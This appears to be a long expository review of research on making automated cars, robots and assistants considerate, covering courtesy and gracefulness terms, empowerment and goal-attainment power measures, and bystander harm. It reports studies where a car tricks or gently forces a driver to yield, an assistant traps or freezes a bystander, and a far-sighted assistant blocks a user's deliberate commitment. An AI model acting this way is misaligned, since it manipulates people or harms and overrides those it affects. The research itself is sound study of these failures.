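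To find out whether people drive courteously, researchers used 153 left lane changes recorded by cameras on Interstate 80 in California. They fitted one cost function with the courtesy term and one without it to 100 of the lane changes, then simulated the other 53 with each. The cost function with the courtesy term produced paths much closer to the real ones. This comparison is more informative than the fit to the first 100, because an extra term nearly always improves a model's fit to the data it was fitted to.

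The result suggests that people consider the driver behind them, but not necessarily for that driver's sake. Someone who leaves a wide gap may be worried about being hit from behind, and the selfish model represented such worries only through one simple formula based on the distances to nearby cars.

Courtesy also requires a model of what the other driver wants. Suppose the car models her as wanting to keep her speed, but she is actually trying to reach an exit. If the car travels alongside her and blocks the exit lane, it receives no penalty, because she can still keep her speed. A measure of her maneuvering room would fall as soon as the car blocked that lane, but it would fall just as much for a driver who didn't want to exit.

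An automated car can be considerate with little loss to itself. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues, 2018) studied two cars that start side by side and must swap lanes before the road ends. Its planner maximizes a weighted sum of both cars' rewards, with a selfishness factor α as the weight on the automated car's reward and 1 − α on the human driver's. The 21 participants saw the road from above and drove with a keyboard.

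The human drivers changed lanes significantly sooner when α was 0.6 than when it was 1 and the car considered only itself (p < 0.05). The automated car also merged sooner with a balanced weight. When each car needs the other to move, yielding a little can get both through faster. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test treated repeated trials by the same people as independent.

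Bansal and colleagues assumed the drivers' preferences instead of learning them from data. In their model, people and the automated car all wanted to reach the other lane, avoid a collision and stay near the middle of the lane. This crude model worked in a task where everyone had the same instructions, but real traffic includes people who are late, lost or looking for a parking space.

### A graceful car that still forces its way

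In *How Shall I Drive?*, Ren, Elliott and colleagues (2019) were concerned about cars being too timid as well as too aggressive. They cite a report from Waymo about an automated car that got stuck at an intersection. Human drivers on the other road never came to a complete stop, so the car kept concluding that they wanted to go first.

The simulated car's objective includes a gracefulness term. To compute it, the car infers how aggressive the human driver is and what she expects the car to do, then works out how she would like it to move. The term is a penalty equal to the squared difference between that motion and the car's own plan, multiplied by a weight β. The rest of the objective comes from a planner that, much like the influence-aware planner, predicts how she will respond to each plan and chooses accordingly.

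The table shows results for six values of β at an intersection with a cautious simulated driver. The second column shows how far the car's movements were from what the driver wanted, so lower numbers mean more graceful driving. The third shows how many time steps passed before the car and the driver were each doing what the other expected.

| β | Departure from what the driver wanted | Steps until agreement | Who went first |
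|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39.4 | 43 | Automated car |
| 0.10 | 31.2 | 44 | Automated car |
| 0.15 | 14.8 | 45 | Human driver |
| 0.30 | 11.2 | 49 | Human driver |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 57 | Human driver |
| 0.70 | 2.2 | 20 | Human driver |

Without the gracefulness term, the departure was 58.3, and the car tricked the driver into believing it was aggressive, so she yielded almost at once. With β at 0.10, the car scored nearly twice as well on gracefulness, but it still reached the intersection slightly before her and, in the researchers' words, gently forced her to yield. They present these "passive-aggressive motions" as an example of the more sophisticated behavior their objective makes possible.

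A considerate objective can therefore still steer the other driver. The gracefulness term penalizes the car for departing from the motion the driver would prefer, but a small departure may make her stop. When the term has a low weight, the car's best plan is to push more gently. The car stopped pushing only when β rose from 0.10 to 0.15.

Some steering of other drivers may be better than none. When both simulated cars were cautious and only reacted to each other, they alternated between moving fast and moving slowly, and neither gained the right of way. The graceful car broke this deadlock. It also coped better with an extremely aggressive driver, because it had already been partly giving way and didn't have to back off suddenly.

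The simulated driver was a program that chose among seven constant speeds, so the values of β mean little for real intersections. But one example is enough to show that measuring what another driver wants and rewarding a car for respecting it doesn't guarantee that the car will let her choose.

### Robots among pedestrians

Researchers have gone further with pedestrians than with drivers in building empowerment into navigation. The usual tests can miss an inconsiderate robot because people adapt so readily. If everyone steps aside, a robot that drives straight through a crowd arrives quickly and hits nobody. In simulations, *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (2025) found that typical measures did not reliably distinguish simplistic navigation programs from considerate ones when the people around the robot cooperated. The paper proposes measuring how intense a conflict is and how much each side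 does to resolve it.

*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from researchers at BMW and the University of Amsterdam, instead rewards the robot for the options it leaves people. The robot also gets a reward for reaching its destination and penalties for colliding or coming too close. The researchers put three-quarters of the weight on empowerment and a quarter on everything else.

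To estimate a pedestrian's empowerment, the software draws a grid around her that records which cells other people occupy and how fast they are moving. One neural network proposes movements she could make, and a second predicts the resulting grid. A third uses the grids before and after a movement to estimate which movement she made. If its estimates are reliable across a wide variety of movements, her actions make a clear difference to her surroundings. The first and third networks are trained together to maximize this combination of variety and reliability, so the software approximates what she could do without using her destination.

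The robot then learned to cross a space with five simulated pedestrians. The researchers compared it with SARL, a navigation method without the empowerment term, and with a robot that the pedestrians couldn't see and therefore didn't avoid.

| Robot | Robot's travel time (s) | Pedestrians' travel time (s) | Jerkiness of the robot's motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible to pedestrians | 11.5 | 9.1 | 0.73 |
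| SARL | 10.6 | 10.7 | 0.77 |
| Trained on human empowerment | 10.9 | 9.1 | 0.51 |

Pedestrians arrived as quickly with the empowerment robot as if they had never noticed it. The robot took 0.3 seconds longer than SARL, but pedestrians arrived 1.6 seconds sooner on average. SARL had learned that people would get out of its way. In one run, it reached its destination after 9.2 seconds, when only two of the five pedestrians had reached theirs. The empowerment robot let people pass and arrived after 10.5 seconds, by which time all five had arrived.

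Thirty people then each controlled one of the pedestrians and rated from 1 to 10 how sociable the robots were. The empowerment robot scored highest, and the differences among the three robots were statistically significant. This is some of the best evidence that people notice and like having their options protected, although they encountered the robots only on a screen.

The same approach could in principle train a car to maximize another driver's empowerment. The grid would have to cover lanes and vehicles, and the network that proposes movements would have to account for how cars turn and brake. The horizon would also have to be longer. A pedestrian can change direction within a step or two, so her options one moment later are a reasonable guide to her freedom, but a driver at highway speed may lose her only way out several seconds before she needs it.

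Baddam and colleagues used empowerment to evaluate robots, running 500 simulated crossings with each of four navigation methods. The pedestrians started around a circle and walked to the opposite side. Their empowerment fell as they converged on the center, recovered as they moved apart, and was lower in larger crowds. A standard measure of discomfort stayed at zero until people were very close together and then jumped, so it did not capture the earlier, gradual loss of freedom.

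However, the researchers note that a robot can have a high empowerment score even if it often fails to reach its destination. The four methods succeeded in 99, 46, 44 and 5 percent of trials. A collision ended the trial, so the average didn't include people's options afterwards. The score also didn't distinguish between two of the methods.

The two papers don't quite measure the same thing. Baddam and colleagues define empowerment as the maximum over everything a pedestrian could do, but their pedestrian network learns to imitate the movements in the data. Their estimate is therefore closer to effective empowerment, which doesn't fall when people lose options they don't use.

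### How much delay is an option worth?

In the lane scene, the automated car has to weigh the driver's options against its own progress. A simple score for each plan is

−delay + w · bits,

where the delay is in seconds, the bits measure the options the plan leaves the driver, and w is the number of seconds the car should be willing to lose to preserve one bit.

Suppose the driver can hold her speed, speed up, slow down or change lanes. If the car waits for her to pass, it loses 4 seconds and she keeps all four options, or 2 bits. If it merges gently, it loses 2 seconds and she can no longer speed up, which leaves three options, or 1.585 bits. If it cuts in, it loses no time and she can only slow down, which leaves one option, or 0 bits. The table shows the scores for three values of w.

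| w (seconds per bit) | Cut in | Merge gently | Wait | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.42 | −2 | Cut in |
| 3 | 0 | 2.75 | 2 | Merge gently |
| 6 | 0 | 7.51 | 8 | Wait |

The gentle merge is better than cutting in when 1.585w exceeds 2, so when w is above about 1.26. Waiting is better than the gentle merge when the extra 0.415 bits are worth more than the extra 2 seconds, so when w is above about 4.82. Between these values, the car merges gently.

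If the score counted options, the gentle merge would be best only when each option was worth between 1 and 2 seconds, a twofold range. Scoring options in bits widens this to almost a fourfold range. Using bits seems reasonable for driving, where a second way out matters more than a fourth.

The mathematics doesn't determine what w should be. Sun and colleagues had the same difficulty with their courtesy weight. They could estimate it from human drivers, but they point out that we may not want a car to copy how people drive. They suggest that a car might be more courteous than people, particularly when it has no passengers.

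If the weight is too high, the car can get stuck, much as the lander's copilot was left hovering. At w = 6, the car should wait for a single driver. If two more drivers are close behind her, waiting for all three takes 12 seconds and scores 0. The gentle merge is then better, assuming it affects only the first driver's options. But a planner that considers only the next driver would wait for the first, make the same calculation for the second, and wait again, so in steady traffic it might never merge.

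The score also doesn't prevent the car from steering the driver, because delay still lowers it. Suppose the car edges towards the line, the driver brakes, and the car merges into the gap after 1 second, leaving her three options. This plan beats the original gentle merge at every value of w, because it takes less time and leaves her the same number of bits. The car would now wait only if w were above 7.23.

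## What if people want fewer options, or cannot use the ones they have?

People often give up options on purpose. A family that decides to have a child will have far fewer places to go on vacation, as *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out, but nobody wants an assistant that hinders people from having children. The paper calls this conflict perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment. People also give up options for shorter periods. A tourist on a deep-sea submarine trip has very few options until the submarine surfaces, and a protester who asks friends to tie her to a tree has even fewer.

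A binding choice rules out some outcomes without adding any, so a score based purely on options always counts it as a loss, even if the person wanted to rule those outcomes out.

Until she binds herself, however, having the option to do so raises her empowerment. Suppose a person can choose among four actions, each of which reliably leads to a different outcome. She has 2 bits of empowerment. One of the actions is binding, and taking it would leave her with only one action, or 0 bits. An assistant that scores only the present moment will leave the binding action open, because blocking it would lower her score to 1.585 bits. An assistant that adds up the scores for two moments, and predicts that she will bind herself at the first, will block the action, because 2 + 0 is less than 1.585 + 1.585. The copilot that hovered instead of landing had the same problem.

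A longer horizon sometimes helps. A lander that hovers until its fuel runs out will crash, so a copilot that looked far enough ahead would land. But money stays useful for years, so an assistant with a very long horizon has a reason to discourage its user from ever spending it.

### Is freedom just the number of options?

Economists met a related problem when they tried to rank menus, meaning sets of options, by how much freedom they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions for such a ranking:

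- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but only ranking menus by their number of options satisfies all three. The first condition implies that a menu with only tea offers as much freedom as a menu with only coffee. The third implies that the menus remain equal when milk is added to both. Repeating such steps makes all menus of the same size equal, and the second condition ranks larger menus above smaller ones. Pattanaik and Xu saw this more as a kind of impossibility result than as advice to count options.

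Cases where counting goes wrong are easy to find. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010), a survey of this research, describes a new graduate named Jill who would most like to be a civil engineer. If one menu offers her engineering and teaching, and another offers three jobs she would hate, counting ranks the second menu higher. The economist Amartya Sen objects that the worth of the options matters, and defines capabilities as the real freedoms people have to achieve things they value and have reason to value. Foster traces the problem to the first condition, because keeping it, even with weaker versions of the other two, allows only rankings that count options up to some maximum.

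Empowerment has the same weakness, since it ranks menus exactly as counting does when every action reliably leads to a different outcome. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three moves. A robot can let her operate seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals. She can flip one switch or none at each move, so 8³ = 512 sequences of events are possible, which gives her 9 bits of empowerment. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the switches and let her reach any of her goals. She can then reach one of the four goals at any of the three moves, or none at all, which makes 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment chooses the switches, so she can't attain any of her goals.

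Economists have also asked why options matter if a person will use only one of them. David Kreps argued in 1979 that flexibility is valuable when people are uncertain about what they will want. If Jill might turn out to prefer teaching, a menu with teaching and engineering is better than one with engineering alone. Foster describes a ranking that puts one menu above another only if its best option is at least as good under every preference she might have, which leaves many pairs of menus unranked. Kenneth Arrow's version can rank any two menus because it assigns a probability to each preference and averages the value of each menu's best option. If every possible preference is equally likely, however, Arrow's method can amount to counting the options in each menu.

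### Counting the goals a person could attain

An assistant that doesn't know what its user wants is in much the same position as someone ranking menus for an undecided Jill. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that it should consider many possible goals and score how well she could attain each of them. Their measure is goal-attainment power:

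I = log2 Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals g on a list of possible ones. A goal is a condition that she might want the world to satisfy. C(g) is her discounted chance of attaining goal g if she pursued it, given her realistic limits, and ζ is a number above 1 that determines how much reliability matters.

C is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if she can't attain it. Otherwise, it is the average of its possible values one step later, multiplied by a discount γ slightly below 1. For example, if she has a 0.8 probability of attaining a goal after three steps and otherwise never attains it, and γ is 0.9, then C is 0.8 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.58.

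Heitzig and Potham give six conditions for C. It must depend only on the probabilities of what happens, be zero only for goals out of reach, and reach 1 only once the goal holds. Its value now must follow from its possible values one step later and rise smoothly when they rise. An outcome that two situations share must not affect which of them is better. Many formulas meet these conditions, and they admit that they picked the simplest.

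Seven further conditions determine how to combine the goals.

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Only how attainable the goals are matters, not which goals they are | The machine doesn't have to judge people's goals |
| Power rises smoothly when any goal becomes more attainable | Every improvement counts, and small changes have small effects |
| Goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which situation gives more power | Comparisons depend only on what differs |
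| Adding an unattainable goal to the list changes nothing | Nobody can alter the score by listing fantasies |
| Shifting some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Reliable options are worth more than gambles |
| Delaying all goals equally never reverses a comparison | The machine ranks distant prospects as it would near ones |
| Power over two unrelated parts of life adds up | Two separate binary choices make 2 bits |

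The first four conditions require a sum with one term for each goal. The fifth and sixth require each term to be C raised to an exponent ζ above 1, and the seventh requires taking the logarithm of the sum. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, illustrates the preference for reliability by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. If ζ is 2, the two certain outcomes give 1 bit. The two coin tosses make four goals reachable with 50 percent probability each, which gives 0 bits.

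The condition that all goals count alike resembles Pattanaik and Xu's condition on single options and has a similar effect. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty scores log2 k bits, whatever the goals are. The worth of her options affects the score only through the choice of which goals to list, so Jill's three hated jobs would add nothing if nobody listed them.

### How this differs from channel capacity

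In the wet-road example, where each of the driver's two maneuvers goes wrong one time in ten, her empowerment is 0.531 bits. Her goal-attainment power with ζ = 2, ignoring delay, is log2(0.9² + 0.9²) = 0.70 bits. On the frozen road, where her maneuvers work half the time and her empowerment is zero, her goal-attainment power is −1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 partly because of how it scores such cases. With ζ = 2, someone who can bring about any of k outcomes has log2 k bits, someone who faces the same outcome whatever she does has 0, and someone who faces k equally likely outcomes she cannot influence has −log2 k. They interpret the negative score as power that belongs to chance. Negative scores arise only in small examples like these, because the full framework requires that a person's present state always satisfy some goal on the list, which keeps the score at zero or above.

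The two measures also treat confusing controls differently. If someone secretly swapped the driver's pedals, her empowerment would stay the same, because the formula assumes the best possible use of her actions, but her goal-attainment power would fall sharply until she learned the new layout. In a related result, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that shuffling which outcome follows from pursuing which goal does not change how much information events carry about a person's goal, even if she never gets what she wants.

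They also compared the measures in 1,000 random 50-state environments where every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had mixed up the controls. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with goal-attainment power (with ζ = 1). The average agreement between the rankings was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The choice of measure therefore matters even in environments without useless switches.

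Calculating goal-attainment power requires much more knowledge about people than calculating empowerment does. The machine doesn't need to know which goal a person has, but it needs a model of how she would pursue every goal on the list, including her likely mistakes, her habits and what she expects others to do. An error in this model can change what the machine offers her.

### When a longer menu is worse

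Heitzig and Potham prove several consequences of their measure in toy cases, usually with one person and a handful of actions. They have announced a companion paper with experiments, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

Their simplest case is a machine that decides how many items to put on a menu. The person wants one of the items but sometimes picks another by mistake. Her chance of picking the one she wants from k items is

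e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where β, as before, measures how reliably she chooses. Each item is a separate possible goal, so her goal-attainment power is

I = log2 k + ζ log2 [e^β / (e^β + k − 1)].

The first term rises as the menu grows, and the second falls because she makes more mistakes. The two effects balance when

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this gives 6.39, and the best whole number is 6. The table compares several menus. Its last column gives the capacity for a perfectly reliable chooser, since channel capacity does not account for a person's mistakes.

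| Items | Chance of getting the one she wants | Goal-attainment power (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 | 5.64 |

A machine that maximized capacity would keep adding items to the menu forever. By the other measure, a menu of 20 items is hardly better than a menu of 2, and any menu of more than 40 is worse than no choice.

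This is a plausible answer to the problem of options people can't use, but it depends heavily on β. The machine will offer about 2 items if it estimates β at 1, and 19 if it estimates β at 3. A machine that underestimates a capable person will therefore hide most of her options, and these may include the one she wanted, because the measure treats all goals alike.

The formula also assumes a flat list. With 36 items in such a list, she finds the right one 17 percent of the time and has 0.13 bits of power. If the machine sorts the items into six groups of six, and she is as good at picking the right group as she is at picking from six items, she succeeds 36 percent of the time and has 2.19 bits. A machine that can organize a menu therefore has a reason to do so before it removes anything.

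### Asking before an irreversible act

People sometimes give an order by mistake, which is a serious problem if the machine can't undo the result. In another of Heitzig and Potham's cases, a person wants the machine to do either A or B, and each order she gives has probability ε of being wrong. The machine chooses in advance how many matching orders in a row, k, it will require before it acts. If she contradicts herself, the process starts again.

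She gets all k answers right with probability (1 − ε)^k and all of them wrong with probability ε^k. Otherwise, she has to start over. Counting the delay, her chance of attaining her goal is

C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / [1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k)].

The table shows the results when she makes mistakes 10 percent of the time and γ is 0.99.

| Orders required | Chance that the machine does the wrong thing | C |
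|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.958 |

The best number of orders is two, so the machine asks her to confirm once. A third order would prevent a few more errors, but not enough to justify the extra time. If she made mistakes only 1 percent of the time, the machine would act on the first order. At 30 percent, it would require three. At 49 percent, it would require only one, because her answers would be little better than chance and asking again would waste time. A machine that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask her to confirm, since capacity does not account for her mistakes.

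This protects people from binding themselves by accident. We can conclude less about people who bind themselves deliberately, because the theorem assumes a machine whose objective counts only the person's power at the moment it chooses k, so options she gives up later don't matter to that objective. If the objective also counted her later power, the machine would have a reason to demand more confirmations than she needs before an act that would leave her few options. Heitzig and Potham argue that the machine will eventually obey, since otherwise she couldn't attain the goal in the first place. Their argument holds for her power before the act, but a far-sighted machine also has to count her power afterwards.

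### Promises by the machine

Heitzig and Potham's result on commitments concerns a machine that limits its own options. In the lane scene, suppose the automated car will wait until the driver has passed, but she doesn't know this. She slows down in case it pulls out. If the car could visibly commit to waiting, she could keep her speed. Goal-attainment power would rise because it depends on what she would do, which depends on what she expects.

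The theorem assumes a single, perfectly rational person who thinks that the machine might take any action it hasn't ruled out, and whose goals don't concern whether it makes commitments. Under these assumptions, a machine that fully maximizes her long-term power does at least as well, and in most cases better, by committing in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham created this incentive to commit by having the machine assume that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They acknowledged choosing this assumption for the incentive rather than for its realism.

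A machine can't explain a complicated policy in full, so Heitzig and Potham also consider a machine with a few buttons, each of which commits it to a different policy. It would choose the policies that together best cover the goals its user might have, much as the programs on a washing machine cover most kinds of laundry. The user can then direct the machine without telling it what she wants.

Promises like these make a machine easier to rely on, which may be the most useful of the three results for everyday assistants. But the theorem doesn't show that the machine would let a person make a binding commitment of her own.

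### What remains of the commitment objection

Goal-attainment power gives a machine a reason to offer people ways to bind themselves. Suppose someone may want either to keep her savings for a year or to spend them. If she wants to save but has a 10 percent chance each month of giving in and spending the money, she will succeed only 28 percent of the time. If she wants to spend, she will certainly succeed. Ignoring delay, her power is 0.11 bits. The machine then offers to lock the money away, and she gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Her chance of saving rises to 93 percent, her chance of spending falls to 90 percent, and her power rises to 0.74 bits. The offer would not raise her power as measured by channel capacity, because saving for a year was already among the outcomes she could bring about.

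But once she accepts, she can no longer spend the money, and her power falls to 0 bits. The machine therefore scores higher for offering the lock but lower once she uses it. Heitzig and Potham's full objective adds up power over time, with extra weight on moments when power is low. A machine that gives enough weight to the future would therefore have a reason to withhold the lock, just as the assistant in the earlier example blocked the binding course.

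The size of the penalty depends on who writes the list of goals. Suppose the list contains 50 vacation destinations and having a child, and a family can attain any of these with certainty. If parenthood leaves them with 10 destinations, their power falls from 5.67 bits to 3.46. If the list instead contains a beach vacation, a mountain vacation and having a child, and the remaining destinations include both kinds, their power stays at 1.58 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that including many variations of one goal can distort the score. They suggest making every possible state a goal, which would mean designers no longer choose the list but would bring the measure closer to counting outcomes again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a machine maximizing the measure can exploit the choice of goals, and they don't claim that any of the measures they studied is a safe objective by itself.

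Heitzig and Potham also mention a compromise with goal inference, in which the machine weights each goal by what it has learned about the person. In the example with three ordinary courses and a binding one, suppose the machine gives the binding course a weight of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Her power is 0 bits before she commits and −0.04 bits afterwards, but −5.06 bits if the machine blocks the binding course, so the machine would let her commit. If it had wrongly given 0.97 to one of the ordinary courses, committing would appear to reduce her power by 6.64 bits, and the machine would block it. The compromise answers the objection only when the machine has correctly inferred what she wants, and avoiding that inference was a main reason for scoring options.

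## What happens to people the assistant is not serving?

An assistant that increases one person's options usually works among other people. A robot helping a nurse shares corridors with patients and other staff, and one helping a disabled person at home shares rooms with family and caregivers. Yang and colleagues cite Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and studies such robots. He thinks that however much a device helps the patient, people won't use it regularly unless it also makes the caregiver's life a lot easier.

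Earlier experiments mostly measured what an assistant did for the person it served. Yang and colleagues added a bystander and measured what happened to both people.

### A second person in the grid

Each simulated world is a small grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. Both people are trying to reach a goal square, and in two of the worlds they have to touch a key first. Each earns a separate reward and both can stand on the goal square at once, so they aren't competing. But they can't walk through each other, and only the assistant can move boxes.

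The researchers first trained the two simulated people together while the assistant moved at random. They then kept the people's behavior fixed and trained the assistant, which couldn't observe either person's goal. Its reward was one of four scores: information under random actions, the variance of end states, discrete choice or entropic choice. All four scores applied only to the user.

| World | What the assistant can do | What it learned |
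|---|---|---|
| Push/Pull Adjacent | Walk around, and push or pull a box next to it | To free the user and shut the bystander in |
| Push Adjacent | Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them back | To help the user less, at a similar cost to the bystander |
| Move Any | Move any box to a free square next to it, without having a body of its own | To increase the user's options at the bystander's expense |
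| Move Any and Freeze | The same, and freeze the bystander for four steps | To freeze the bystander more and more often |

In all four worlds and with all four scores, the bystander lost a statistically significant amount of control.

In the first world, the user starts trapped in a corner, and the bystander, who starts with more freedom, needs to get through a narrow hallway. The assistant pushes a box to the right, which gives the user more room but blocks the hallway. It could pull the box back, but it never does, because the bystander's options don't count towards its score. According to Yang and colleagues, the assistant would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box where it was.

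If the two solutions had earned exactly the same score, training would probably have produced the harmless one at least some of the time. Pushing the box may have been easier to learn, or shutting the bystander in may have raised the user's score slightly, because a bystander who walks around can get in the user's way. The fourth world fits the second explanation. Nobody rewarded the assistant for freezing the bystander, but the user's empowerment rose as the assistant did it more.

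Limiting what a machine can change is a common safety measure, but it did not protect the bystander in the second world. Taking away the assistant's ability to pull boxes made it less useful to the user and made some of the damage permanent.

### What hand-built worlds can show

To check that the result didn't depend on one arrangement of goals, the researchers generated 110 variations of the first world. They moved the key and the goals but kept the walls, boxes and starting positions the same. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the user's empowerment rose during training while the bystander's fell. This happened in 106 of the 110 variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, and the assistant couldn't block it with the box.

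This is strong evidence that the harm doesn't require two people to want conflicting things, but much weaker evidence about other buildings. The assistant's score ignores goals and the floor plan never changed, so the assistant solved nearly the same problem 110 times.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the harm requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person or robot can pass through at a time. In an open room, the bystander would walk around the box. They designed the grids by hand to include bottlenecks. They also trapped the user in a corner to make the contrast as clear as possible, although they say the harm can occur when the user isn't trapped.

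The grids therefore show that an assistant can harm a bystander without malice or any mistake about the user's goal, but not how often this would happen in a real home. Real homes have many doorways and corridors where a box could block someone, but a real bystander could ask the robot to move it.

### Adding the bystander to the score

The obvious remedy is joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximizes the sum of the user's empowerment and the bystander's. Yang and colleagues expected this to fail, but it largely protected the bystander. Across the 106 layouts where the original objective did harm, they report that the bystander gained empowerment in 52 percent and was not significantly affected in the other 48 percent. (Their appendix counts 51 layouts in the first group and 55 in the second, so the main text seems to have the two percentages the wrong way round.)

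In the layouts where the bystander gained, the bystander's empowerment was only about 2 percent higher than with an assistant that moved at random. Joint empowerment mostly stopped the assistant from doing harm.

Compared with the original objective, joint empowerment significantly raised the bystander's reward but lowered the user's (p < 0.001 for both). In the original hallway layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

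It isn't clear why the user had to lose anything. If stepping aside helps the user as much as pushing the box does, an assistant that counts both people's options should step aside. Either the two solutions weren't equally good for the user, or training on the sum of both people's options failed to find the solution that was better overall. The experiments don't show whether the conflict comes from the environment or from the training method.

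An earlier abstract by Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, presented extensions of empowerment that let an assistant empower one person without harming another. The full paper describes a trade-off instead and presents joint empowerment as unlikely to work with many bystanders, since the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

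### Giving the most weight to the least powerful

A plain sum also ignores how power is distributed. Two people with 2 bits each have the same total as one person with 4 bits and another with none. Heitzig and Potham propose a different way to combine people's power:

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over everyone affected, I is a person's goal-attainment power in bits, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a positive number that determines how strongly the machine favors people with little power. The table shows what happens with two people when ξ is 1.

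| Power of each person (bits) | Plain sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 4 and 0 | 4 | −0.09 |

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions, as they did for individual power. Adding an infinitely powerful person to the group must not change the score, so that the score focuses on people who lack power. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the score, as long as the weaker person doesn't end up with more. Some losses to one person must also be so serious that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.

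The formula is easiest to understand when ξ is 1. Someone who can reliably attain n goals has log2 n bits, which makes 2^(−I) equal to 1/n. The machine therefore minimizes the sum of everyone's 1/n. Reducing a person from two attainable goals to one raises that sum by a half. If another person already has two goals, giving them even a million more lowers the sum by less than a half, so their gain can't offset the first person's loss of their last choice.

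This protection is limited because several people's gains can together outweigh one person's loss. Suppose three people have two attainable goals each, which is 1 bit of power. With ξ at 1, the machine would take away one person's last choice if that gave each of the others more than four goals. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each can outweigh the loss of that choice if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting it against gains to 100 such people would require a ξ of about 6.7.

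### The price of strong inequality aversion

When two people have similar amounts of power, the machine can take options from one if it gives the other moderately more. An example in the 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's work implies that, with ξ at 1, the machine could take one option from a person with 20 if it gave two more to someone else with 20, or five more to someone with 40.

The rate becomes extreme when people are very unequal. Suppose one person can attain 1,024 goals and another can attain two. If the machine could leave them with four each, P would rise from 0.997 to 1, so the machine would take away 1,020 of the first person's goals to give the second person two more. With a higher ξ, it would accept even larger losses for the same gain.

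Heitzig and Potham concede that their conditions may seem extreme, but defend them on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights. Minimal rights are a good reason to protect a person's last real choice, but a much weaker reason to take nearly everything from someone who has a lot.

The score P also depends on who is included. If a third person joins two others and all three have 2 bits each, P falls from 1 to 0.42, although nobody has lost anything. Heitzig and Potham expect similar difficulties in very large settings, including disputes about who counts as human.

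The formula also doesn't give a bystander a veto. Suppose that in the hallway the trapped user can attain one goal and the bystander can attain 16, so P is −0.09. If the assistant steps aside, both can attain 16 goals and P is 3. If it frees the user by plugging the hallway and leaves the bystander with four goals, P is 1.68. The assistant would step aside if it could, but if plugging the hallway were the only way to free the user, both it and an assistant that maximized the plain sum would do so.

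Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant working for a particular user should pursue that user's goals only through actions that it doesn't expect to reduce people's aggregate power in the long run. This limit would still allow the assistant to plug the hallway, because the user's gain outweighs the bystander's loss. A separate penalty for making the bystander worse off, like the courtesy term that Sun and colleagues gave their cars, could prevent this if weighted heavily enough, but the user would then stay trapped.

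Nobody seems to have tested the formula with more than one person. In the only experiment in the 2025 version, a robot in a small grid learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the way of a single simulated person. It did so in all five training runs, but it never had to choose between people.

An automated car would face such choices routinely, because it often gives one driver room by taking it from another. Suppose the car slows down to let a driver in the left lane pass. She keeps four options, but a driver close behind the car can only brake. If the car merges into a moderate gap instead, each driver has two options. The drivers have 2 bits in total under either plan, so the plain sum doesn't favor either. With ξ at 1, P is −0.32 if the car slows down and 0 if it merges, so the car would merge.

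### One shared assistant or one each

Software assistants built on language models also affect people other than their users. An assistant that takes notes in a meeting records everyone present, and one that can read a user's email can draw conclusions about the people who wrote to that user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed for one user that came to involve others. It identified 118 distinct risks, and researchers had built or tested a response to only 27 percent of them. The review found no demonstrated method for turning several people's preferences into a plan that is both feasible and fair.

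An assistant shared by several people needs a rule for settling conflicts between them. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that training with a single user doesn't provide such a rule, so a model may side with whoever words a request most assertively. A formula like P is one possible rule, but these studies didn't train assistants to increase people's options.

Giving each person a separate assistant doesn't remove the conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios in which people had to share something, such as a budget or a clinic's calendar. Separate assistants produced worse results for the group in all four settings.

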